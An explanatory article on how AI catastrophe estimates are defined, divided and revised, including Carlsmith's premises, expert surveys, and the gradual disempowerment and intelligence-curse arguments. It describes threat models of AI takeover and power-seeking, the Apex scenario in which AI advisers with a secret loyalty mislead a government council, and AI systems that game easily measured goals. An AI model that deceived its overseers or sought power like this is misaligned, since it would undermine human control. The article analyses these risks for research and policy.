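# The shift in AI risk estimates toward power concentration and gradual disempowerment, 2024 to 2026

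## What counts as an AI catastrophe and how an estimate is divided

Since the early 2000s, philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have tried to estimate the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Most of them publish a single percentage, which combines several quite different ways this could happen. A forecaster who takes the figure seriously has to decide how much of it to assign to each, and that division is the risk split.

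Before 2024, the best-known estimates mostly covered one scenario, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. Since then, writers have paid much more attention to two others, in which a few people use AI to take control or humanity gradually loses its influence without a takeover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls the gradual accounts "a new class" of scenarios alongside the conventional ones. Whether anyone's probabilities also changed is a separate question, and answering it requires care with terms and arithmetic.

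### Three routes to catastrophe

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals that their makers did not intend seize control from humans. Many sources call this "loss of control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which introduced the term "existential risk", gives a short example. Somebody asks a superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human intellect, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does this without malice, because its makers gave it a goal that didn't include keeping them alive.

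Extreme power concentration means that a small group of humans makes all the important decisions about the future. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists, which sets off an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress as AI improves AI. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council, where Apex holds three of nine seats and supplies the computer systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's AI models forecast economic collapse and the proposal fails. Those models have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve Apex while appearing to serve the council. By 2035 Apex's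 executives could seize the council but do not need to. A faster variant is the AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a state illegitimately.

In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them there. Competition forces firms along at each step, so this can happen without a malicious actor or a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stakes with a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can rely on buying one because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for pay, and because her own work gives her money to spend. If AI does all of this work better and more cheaply, including her own job, she may live well for a while on dividends or a state income, but in a fast-growing economy that has less and less to do with what people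 want. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable.

### What the definitions cover

An existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's original wording, is any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss of potential has to be permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. A Reich that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe under this definition.

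Bostrom then sorted the possibilities into four groups. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into what he called posthumanity. A shriek is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a whimper is one that slowly loses the things people value. A badly programmed superintelligence is a bang if it annihilates humankind and a shriek if it takes over and carries out its faulty goals. The shrieks also include a repressive world regime, which Bostrom said could arise if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and selected its goals. This is a description of extreme power concentration from more than twenty years before the recent wave of writing about it. A looser precedent for gradual disempowerment is the whimper in which evolutionary pressure erodes humanity's potential and even its core values,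 though Bostrom was describing a civilisation already past the human stage and a process that might take a long time.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaced the four groups with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Human dictatorship fits two of them. A stable global regime could cause permanent stagnation by blocking further technological change, and Bostrom noted that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. It would be a flawed realisation if humanity reached full technological maturity under rulers who wasted nearly all of its value.

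The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and his examples include ways of "getting locked into a failed world". He distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. According to a reference entry on the EA Forum, he also divides dystopias by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, some of the inhabitants want it and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An undesired dystopia is wanted by nobody but persists because what is rational for each person is ruinous for everyone together. This second kind fairly describes gradual disempowerment, and Ord wrote about it five years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper.

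So the concept already included permanent dictatorship by 2024, but people had often used the word more narrowly. Bostrom remarked in 2013 that most discussion up to then had dealt only with extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found the same habit and cited a research centre whose website defined existential risk as a threat to the existence of the species. The word has therefore had two definitions. The narrow one counts only misaligned takeover or extinction, and the wide one also counts permanent human dictatorship and gradual disempowerment.

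The wide definition is harder to apply than extinction because it requires a value judgement. Whether a world under a permanent oligarchy has lost most of its potential depends on what the oligarchs do and what the forecaster values. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that such a world might have enormous material wealth, and that rulers secure in their power would have less reason for repression, but it does not find these points compelling. The forecaster's moral theory also matters. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian could consider a world dystopian even if everyone in it lived for ever like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because so much more happiness had been possible.

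When a catastrophe happens is also open to dispute. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys whether to define it by looking forward from the event or back from the eventual outcome, and whether to measure lost potential or lost expected value. If a clique takes over the world and has an even chance of governing it well, the takeover may already be a catastrophe when measured by expected value. Looking back from the eventual outcome, it was one only if the clique governed badly. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about coups could therefore publish estimates that differ by a factor of two.

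### What a probability needs before anyone can compare it

Two researchers can agree completely about the risks from AI and still give different chances of catastrophe, such as 10 and 20 per cent. To compare their estimates, a reader has to know which outcome each researcher meant, by what date, on what assumptions, and whether the categories within each total overlap.

Small changes in the outcome being forecast can change the estimate a lot. In a survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the aggregate forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, the forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116. Estimates of catastrophe have the same weakness. Bostrom supported the range he called typical for total existential risk this century with a footnote citing a poll about extinction and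 an extinction rate from a government review, neither of which covers a permanent dictatorship. Forecasts of coups need similar care. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI-enabled coup in even a very powerful country does not yet give anyone control of all the important decisions about the future.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a probability below 25 per cent would be misguided, but he gave no deadline. If the yearly risk *h* stays constant, the risk over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, so a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent becomes about 9.5 per cent over a century, and a 10 per cent risk over 20 years becomes roughly 33 per cent over 75. A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for AI, since the danger is plausibly concentrated in the years when machines overtake people, so an estimate for one period can't be reliably converted into an estimate for another.

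People often leave out the conditions when they repeat an estimate. The median respondent in the same survey gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress two years after human-level machine intelligence. That figure applies only if such intelligence arrives, so someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of it arriving this century should put the unconditional chance of both at 10 per cent.

Dividing an estimate by type of catastrophe can also lead to double counting. Bostrom described a "direct" method for estimating humanity's prospects, which adds up the probability of each way of failing and subtracts the sum from one. This works only if no future falls into two categories. If a forecaster puts misaligned takeover at 8 per cent and extreme power concentration at 6, and counts the same 3 per cent of futures under both, her total is 11 per cent, but adding her published figures gives 14.

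### Probability and share

Each route to catastrophe has an absolute probability, which is the chance that it happens, and a share, which is that probability divided by the total for all routes. If no two routes can happen together, the share is the chance that a catastrophe, if there is one, comes by that route. A route's probability and share can change quite differently. The invented figures below show this for a forecaster who becomes more hopeful about controlling AI systems and changes her mind about nothing else.

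| Route | Earlier probability | Earlier share | Later probability | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 12% | 60% | 4% | 33% |
| Extreme power concentration | 4% | 20% | 4% | 33% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 4% | 20% | 4% | 33% |
| All three | 20% | 100% | 12% | 100% |

Power concentration has gone from a fifth of her risk to a third. A newspaper could report that accurately, and most readers would wrongly conclude that she now thinks dictatorship more likely. A share can also fall when the risk itself rises. If she had raised power concentration from 4 to 6 per cent and misaligned takeover from 12 to 24, and left gradual disempowerment at 4, the share of power concentration would have fallen to about 18 per cent even though she thought it one and a half times as likely as before. Shares are useful for dividing a fixed budget of money or researchers, but they don't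 show whether the world has become more dangerous.

### Where the routes run together

These divisions assume that each bad future fits one category, but 80,000 Hours admits in its notes that this often isn't the case. AI systems could concentrate power for themselves, either by seeking it or through gradual disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours sees no "clean distinction" between that and humans concentrating power, since many scenarios will involve some of both. It limits its article to human power partly because some dynamics are specific to human actors and partly because it already covers the AI forms elsewhere. Those are sensible reasons to limit an article, but forecasters can't use them to classify scenarios that involve both.

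The Apex story could fit more than one category, and a citizen living through it might not see the difference. By 2035 AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and control what the other members see. The executives believe that this serves their vision. If the systems have acquired a different goal and nobody can check, the same events amount to a misaligned takeover. If the executives gradually lose track of what the systems do in their name, the story is one of gradual disempowerment.

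Another of the charity's notes compares gradual disempowerment with power concentration and finds them "highly overlapping" but not identical. The forces that could disempower all humans could also disempower most of them and leave a few with all the power. However, gradual disempowerment includes futures in which no human holds any power, while power concentration always leaves some humans in charge and includes sudden, deliberate seizures. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often concerns AI that concentrates power in a small human group, and they add the possibility that people effectively hand a great deal of power to AI systems.

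Intent looks like a better dividing line. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it, classing gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Intent distinguishes this from a coup by a colonel with a drone army, but it is less useful for classifying a company that lobbies for automation because it is profitable and becomes powerful enough to write the rules. The same taxonomy describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions until a critical event triggers the catastrophe, whereas the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no trigger. Jedlička doubts that gradual disempowerment would proceed smoothly, and expects interpretation, mobilisation and conflict to make it branch, reverse or jump. If he is right, some futures that begin as gradual disempowerment will end in what a forecaster would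 have classified as a coup.

The likelihood of each route also depends on the others. A single developer without rivals would feel less pressure to skimp on safety, so concentration might lower the risk of a misaligned takeover, although 80,000 Hours thinks the struggle to reach that position could raise it. Would-be dictators may hold back if they suspect their AI would turn on them. A runaway lead in AI research makes a takeover by either people or misaligned AI easier. A forecaster who revises the estimate for one route will therefore often have good reason to revise the others.

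The shift in the literature since 2024 may have several explanations. Forecasters may have responded to new information, which ought to change their estimates because probability is, as Bostrom observed, "indexed to time". They may instead have started to count outcomes that the definitions had always included but the estimates had left out. Or the shift may reflect how people choose what to work on. 80,000 Hours considers how neglected a problem is as well as its scale, and it knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration. Such neglect can justify more attention even if the odds haven't changed. The charity now lists extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though it still ranks power-seeking AI takeover first.

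## How estimates divided the risk before 2024

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in ten. Because this estimate covers only unaligned AI, it excludes a dictatorship maintained with AI that obeyed the dictator perfectly, even though Ord's definition of existential catastrophe included enforced dystopias. Over the next three years, several other researchers published estimates detailed enough to show how much of the risk they assigned to takeover by AI systems and how much to everything else.

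### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, splits one story about misaligned takeover into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier claims are true. The story concerns systems he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having more power over people.

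| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the claims above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would do so but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
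| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (say, over a trillion dollars of damage) | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives the report's headline estimate of about 5 per cent. Carlsmith supported the first probability with other people's forecasts, including a model based on comparisons with the human brain that puts the chance of transformative AI by 2070 above 65 per cent. He based the second mostly on the usefulness of planning and a good understanding of the world, which tasks such as running a company or a series of experiments seem to require.

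Carlsmith doubted the third and fifth claims most. If both were certain, the total would be 32 per cent. The third depends largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with a faulty goal will usually have a reason to seek it. He illustrated this with an OpenAI experiment in which AI players learned hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to grab the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. But he thought developers might be able to train this tendency away, because training would presumably select against any power-seeking that people could observe. On the fifth claim, he expected people to respond to serious incidents with recalls, laws and perhaps bans, as they had held back from human cloning. Climate change made him less hopeful, because decades of warnings had not solved it.

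Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. When he put low and high values into the six premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that it was now above 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total, but modest changes to the premises could explain the increase. For example, raising the third and fifth probabilities from 40 to 56 per cent would roughly double the total. He was still estimating the same outcome, so the revision reflected a higher probability of misaligned takeover rather than a wider definition.

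### What the premises exclude

Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate covers only power-seeking that an AI system's designers did not intend and that comes from problems with the system's objectives. It would exclude a general seizing a country with robot soldiers he had built to follow his every order, because the robots would be doing what he intended. Carlsmith knew that designers might have bad intentions. In a footnote, he imagined Bob, who wants to maximise paperclips, building a second paperclip maximiser called Fred. On Carlsmith's definition, Fred is fully aligned with Bob. An AI system with a secret loyalty would be aligned in the same sense if its designers had put the loyalty there.

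The word "unintended" excludes coups. The fifth premise alone wouldn't exclude them, because a junta of ten people would also leave nearly all of humanity without power.

Carlsmith's estimate partly covers slow loss of control. It doesn't require a single dominant machine, and it allows for many misaligned systems that compete with one another and gain power peacefully by selling useful goods and services. But these systems must seek power, so his premises don't apply if they simply do the jobs people give them until people no longer matter. Carlsmith left this case out because he thought people could handle it. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist being stopped, so he found it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. Later accounts of gradual disempowerment reject that assumption.

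Carlsmith described his subject as "a very specific type of worry" and gave no figure for other worries. His disagreement with the researcher Andrew Critch is some evidence that he considered them smaller. Critch had argued that the field should concentrate on situations with many people and many AI systems. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel substantially better if someone solved the problem of making one system do what one person intends.

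When Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) on the EA Forum, a reader asked for his estimate of existential risk from AI of every kind. The reader pointed out that an author can lower an estimate by defining its category narrowly, which leaves some of the danger out. Unless the author also estimates the broader category, readers may feel safer than they should. Another commenter objected that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent amounted to 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster would happen. Carlsmith had allowed a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that didn't strictly fit his premises, but this did not answer the first reader's question, because those scenarios still involved AI systems seeking power for themselves.

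### The survey of 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The answers directly measure how respondents divided the risk among the scenarios. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the questions to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

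Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned AI. In "Superintelligence", a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The other two came from Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, an early account of slow loss of control. In one, AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence eventually fail catastrophically. In the other, systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. The remaining scenarios were a war between humans that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

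The median answer for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20. These medians add up to at most 82.5 per cent, rather than 100, because the respondent in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. To find the share of the risk from misaligned AI, Clarke and colleagues therefore added up each respondent's answers for the three misaligned AI scenarios and then took the median, which was 50 per cent. The real share was probably a little higher, since some respondents used "other" to describe variations on those three scenarios.

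So in 2020 the typical specialist already assigned about half of the risk to causes other than misaligned AI. The share from dictatorship is less clear, because the survey defined misuse only as intentional misuse that causes an existential catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), a blog post about the full unpublished results, interpreted this to include a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever, billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy, and terrorists with new superweapons. On that reading, the median for misuse, at most an eighth of the total, covers both terrorism and human power grabs.

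According to the same post, the median respondent gave about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe. Multiplying this by the shares puts misaligned AI at roughly 5 percentage points and misuse at roughly 1. The calculation is crude, for the same reason that adding medians is unsafe, but it gives an idea of how small this group thought the risk from human misuse was. This surprised the blogger, who had expected misuse to rank above the more speculative scenarios, if only because it could happen sooner.

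The averages hide wide disagreement. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 per cent, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Respondents' jobs may also have influenced their answers. Astral Codex Ten reported that those in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and those in technical work somewhat more about technical failure.

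In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, 69 per cent of respondents also said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. The researchers warned against concluding that people had stopped believing in its premises, because some might have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. Either way, well before 2024 the field had begun to move away from the scenario in which one machine suddenly takes over, though much of that movement was towards other kinds of misaligned AI.

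### Grace on whose goals AI labour will serve

Katja Grace, known for her surveys of machine learning researchers, worked out her own estimate of AI risk in a 2023 talk. She treated thinking as a resource, like petrol, that people use to pursue their goals. Humanity produces about eight billion years of thinking annually, and it is distributed fairly evenly because each person has one brain. AI could produce vastly more, and Grace asked whose goals it would serve. She immediately raised the possibility that the new supply would be very unequally distributed, or go to people with bad goals. This is a worry about concentrated human power, but her calculation then dealt with AI agents that have bad goals.

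Grace guessed that agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals, would do 28 per cent of AI thinking and could devote half of it to their own ends. She also guessed that agents would capture a fifth of the thinking done by AI tools, which have no goals. If half of the agents' goals are bad, the agents' own thinking contributes 7 per cent of all AI thinking to bad futures (0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the thinking captured from tools contributes another 7.2 per cent (0.72 × 0.2 × 0.5). The total rounds to the 14 per cent that she reported.

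An average of 14 per cent doesn't show how often the bad side would win, so Grace later built a model with a range of values for each guess. In 27 per cent of the resulting worlds, more thinking went to bad futures than to good ones. She lowered this to 18 per cent, partly because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way, and partly because humans might still own the money and other resources. Her overall probability of doom that morning was 19 per cent. She admitted that she was making the numbers up, so the difference shouldn't be read as a 1 per cent estimate for everything except takeover by AI agents.

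In the same talk, Grace argued that AI systems might not need exactly the right values for the future to go well. She said that if some other human decided the long-run future, she could quite plausibly like the result. Someone who believes this can think a permanent dictatorship fairly likely and still assign very little existential risk to it.

### Christiano's two totals

Paul Christiano, who had led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, gave the most complete breakdown. People often asked him for the probability of "a really bad outcome from AI", and in April 2023 he answered several versions of the question separately. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduced his numbers and collected diagrams of how they relate.

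Christiano gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, with 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for takeover by smarter systems that AI builds later. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. His largest figure was a 46 per cent chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years. It is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without takeover, and 15 for ruining the future in some other way during very fast technological change. In this last case, he suggested, people might drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments.

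A takeover that kills most people counts toward both the 22% chance of takeover and the 20% chance that most people die. Separating out this overlap leaves four outcomes whose probabilities can be added without double counting.

| Outcome | Probability | In the 22% for takeover | In the 20% for mass death | In the 46% for a ruined future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
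| AI takeover, most humans survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| No takeover, most humans die | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| No takeover, most humans survive, future ruined another way | 15% | No | No | Yes |

Subtraction gives only an approximate figure for a takeover that most people survive, because Christiano set a ten-year limit for the deaths but none for takeover. He told a reader, though, that he expected nearly all the takeover risk to fall within those ten years.

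Takeover therefore makes up 22 of the 46 points, or 48 per cent. This surprised people who knew Christiano's work. One had thought his total was closer to 20 per cent than to 50, and asked what to call the larger number when most of it wasn't "from AI" in Christiano's view. Another commenter, whose estimates were otherwise similar, was more sceptical of the 24 points outside takeover, arguing that the world is robust and that derailing it would take active effort.

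Human dictatorship has no separate figure here, but it presumably belongs in the 15 per cent, under permanent dystopia. A commenter on Young's post questioned whether it did. He argued that if AI kept a single immortal dictator in power, the dictator might mellow over thousands of years, change his values or lose interest in ruling. Such a world would be awful for a very long time but not irreversibly ruined. The commenter thought an oligarchy kept in place by AI was far more likely than one-man rule.

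Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent the next. Only his estimate of a 15 per cent chance that humans build AI systems that take over had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

### Takeover's share of the older estimates

People who repeated the estimates left out most of this detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed one estimate each from several well-known figures: Christiano at 10 to 20 per cent, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35 and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 90. It also included a 50 from Holden Karnofsky "on a somewhat related question". Fortune (2023) then quoted two figures that Christiano had given in one podcast interview. He put the chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead at 10 to 20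 per cent, and the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at up to "50-50". A reader who saw the first number in March and the second in May could have wrongly concluded that he had become much more pessimistic.

In June 2023, Matthew Barnett answered the forum question *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*. He put the probability of doom at a single-digit percentage if doom meant that AI systems suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone, but higher if it meant human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods.

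How much of an older estimate concerned takeover therefore depends on what its author was estimating. Ord's one in ten, Carlsmith's 5 per cent and Grace's calculation covered only AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, although Grace had also mentioned the human danger. But when Clarke and colleagues asked about every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, the median share assigned to misaligned AI was half, and Christiano's figures for a ruined future give almost the same proportion. A forecaster who assigns half of the risk to other causes today is thus very close to the 2020 survey's result, though far from Carlsmith's report.

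The baselines for the newer routes, extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment, are much less precise. Christiano's 15 per cent covers dictatorship along with collective madness and bad commitments, and the survey's misuse category combines oligarchs with terrorists. Some of the risk from gradual disempowerment falls under the survey's scenario about easily measured goals, and perhaps some under "other". These categories give a rough idea of how likely people could have thought each danger was, but none of these sources has a separate probability for either one to compare with later figures.

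## The gradual disempowerment paper of 2025

Carlsmith left gradual disempowerment out of his estimate because he thought people would notice and correct it in time. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published a paper arguing that people might not. In July, they presented a version of it at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

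"Gradual Disempowerment" discusses why institutions treat people as well as they do and what would happen if the main reason went away. It is an argument and reports no experiments.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, and they see two causes. One is explicit control, which people exercise when they vote or choose one product over another. The other is that institutions depend on human work, thought and cooperation, which gives them a reason to treat people decently even between elections. A government that needs engineers builds universities, and an army that needs conscripts has to consider what their families think. This implicit pressure is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

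AI could remove institutions' dependence on people. If machines do nearly all useful work better and more cheaply, a government or company can thrive while the people around it do badly. Explicit control then weakens too, because consumers without wages have little to spend and voters struggle to supervise a government whose workings they can't follow. The core of the argument, as Kulveit put it in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post about the debate, is that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to it, and that we should expect it to serve them less when human thinking stops being useful.

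*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and that AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. A company that profits from compulsive gambling, for example, is currently limited by what its staff can think of and are willing to do.

Competition makes it hard for anyone to avoid replacing people with AI. A manager who keeps human staff out of loyalty will lose business to one who doesn't, and a general who insists on human judgement may lose to a faster enemy. Both can see where this leads and still have good reason to rely more on AI.

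### The economy, culture and the state

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI able to substitute for human thinking in general could do the new jobs as well. People would lose their wages and then their influence as customers, so production would follow their wishes less closely. Managers would also have reason to let AI decide what to build and where to invest, since a firm that waits for human approval moves more slowly than its rivals.

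"Gradual Disempowerment" uses "culture" to mean beliefs, customs, art, ideologies and everyday relationships. Until now, all of these have had to spread through human minds, so a sect that left its members unable to work or raise children tended to die out. AI systems can already write songs and arguments and keep people company. If they come to produce and spread most culture, an ideology that is terrible for people could prosper, because it would no longer depend on healthy, productive followers.

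The researcher Tom Davidson, who disputes much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, calls this a great point, but he doubts that culture would go wrong while people still had the money. He argues that AI might supply nearly everything people read and watch, but human demand would decide what succeeded. People harmed by manipulative content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. He doesn't claim this settles the matter. His argument also depends on people keeping their economic power, and the main dispute about the paper is whether they would.

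States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them in all these roles. Politicians might begin by asking AI systems which laws to pass, then leave the drafting to them, and eventually rely on them to explain what the law is. Each step could improve government. Jedlička describes the end point as an effective "techno-bureaucratic state" without the means of democratic participation. Such a state would also have less reason to fear its citizens, because drones would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers sometimes do.

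### A state that stops taxing wages

The fullest account of the incentives is *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025). It argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Governments that live off such resources, called rentier states, gain little revenue from educating their citizens, so many don't. Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government in this position.

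A hypothetical country shows how the incentive changes. At first, it earns most of its income from human work. Later, AI firms have doubled the size of the economy and replaced most of the workers, while tax rates have stayed the same.

| | Before AI firms dominate | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 100 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,900 |
| Revenue from a 30% tax on wages | 180 | 30 |
| Revenue from a 15% tax on profits | 60 | 285 |
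| Total revenue | 240 | 315 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 10% |
| Extra revenue if better schools raise wages by 10% | 18 | 3 |
| Extra revenue if new power stations raise profits by 5% | 3 | 14 |

Suppose the schools and the power stations each cost 10. Before the change, the schools more than pay for themselves and the power stations lose money, and afterwards the reverse is true. A finance minister looking only at the budget would now cut the schools, even without any ill will. Workers have also lost their best threat, a general strike. It would once have cost the government most of its revenue, because firms couldn't make profits without staff, but now it would put at risk only 30 of the 315 in revenue.

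However, the government is almost a third richer than it was. It can afford to look after everyone better than before and has lost only the financial reason to do so. How people fare therefore depends on politics, and oil states have a mixed record of looking after their people.

Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained extremely poor. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt pushes autocrats to build welfare states, as most Gulf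 monarchies did.

Drago and Laine also suggest watching where states get their revenue to tell when the curse is taking hold. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. If rich countries start to depend on AI firms for similar shares of their revenue, the incentives have changed. But the incentive alone does little to determine how citizens fare. Norway and Congo depend on resources to a similar degree, yet Norway has a wealth fund worth over 300,000 dollars per citizen, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than 2.15 dollars a day.

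Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. This ought to reassure people in today's rich democracies, which would start receiving AI revenue from roughly the position Norway was in. Drago and Laine reply that AI is a harder test than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its rulers know the oil will run out. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would also have less to fear from the kind of revolt that Oman's rulers wanted to prevent. This argument is persuasive about autocracies. For democracies, it shows that much more would depend on elections, but not that elections would fail.

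### Why a loss in one place is hard to repair from another

Voters in the invented country might try to use the state to correct the economy by raising the tax on AI firms and paying everyone an income from it. But the firms now supply nine-tenths of the state's revenue and can threaten to move abroad. Governments also compete with one another, and Drago and Laine warn that a country that funds a basic income this way could fall behind the rest.

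People might then try to build a cultural movement strong enough to make politicians act. But by this stage the same firms may produce most of what people read and watch, and many voters may be fond of the AI systems that the movement wants to restrict. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems generally influence one another in this way, with money shaping policy and opinion, and changes in opinion altering what politicians and firms can do. People would use each system to repair the others, but each is losing its own incentive to serve people.

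"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the final state would be an existential catastrophe because the loss could be worldwide and effectively irreversible. Humanity would no longer decide its own future. That could meet a broad definition of the term even if the disempowerment were only relative and everyone lived comfortably. If the disempowerment became absolute, humanity could die out without anyone intending it.

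Most objections to the paper concern the last step of its argument, that people would lose influence permanently. This is much harder to accept than the claim that they would lose influence at all.

### Christiano, Critch and what the paper added

The survey by Clarke and colleagues took its scenario about easily measured goals from Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He observed that it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. In his scenario, as such systems take over more of the economy and government, the official figures improve while the world gets worse. Millions of systems that are good at protecting the figures then obstruct attempts to fix the problem.

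Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies, one after another, automate their management to keep up with competitors and begin to trade mostly among themselves. The network of companies, which he called a production web, grows too fast and becomes too complicated for people to steer. It eventually uses up resources that humans need to live, even though no single machine has taken over.

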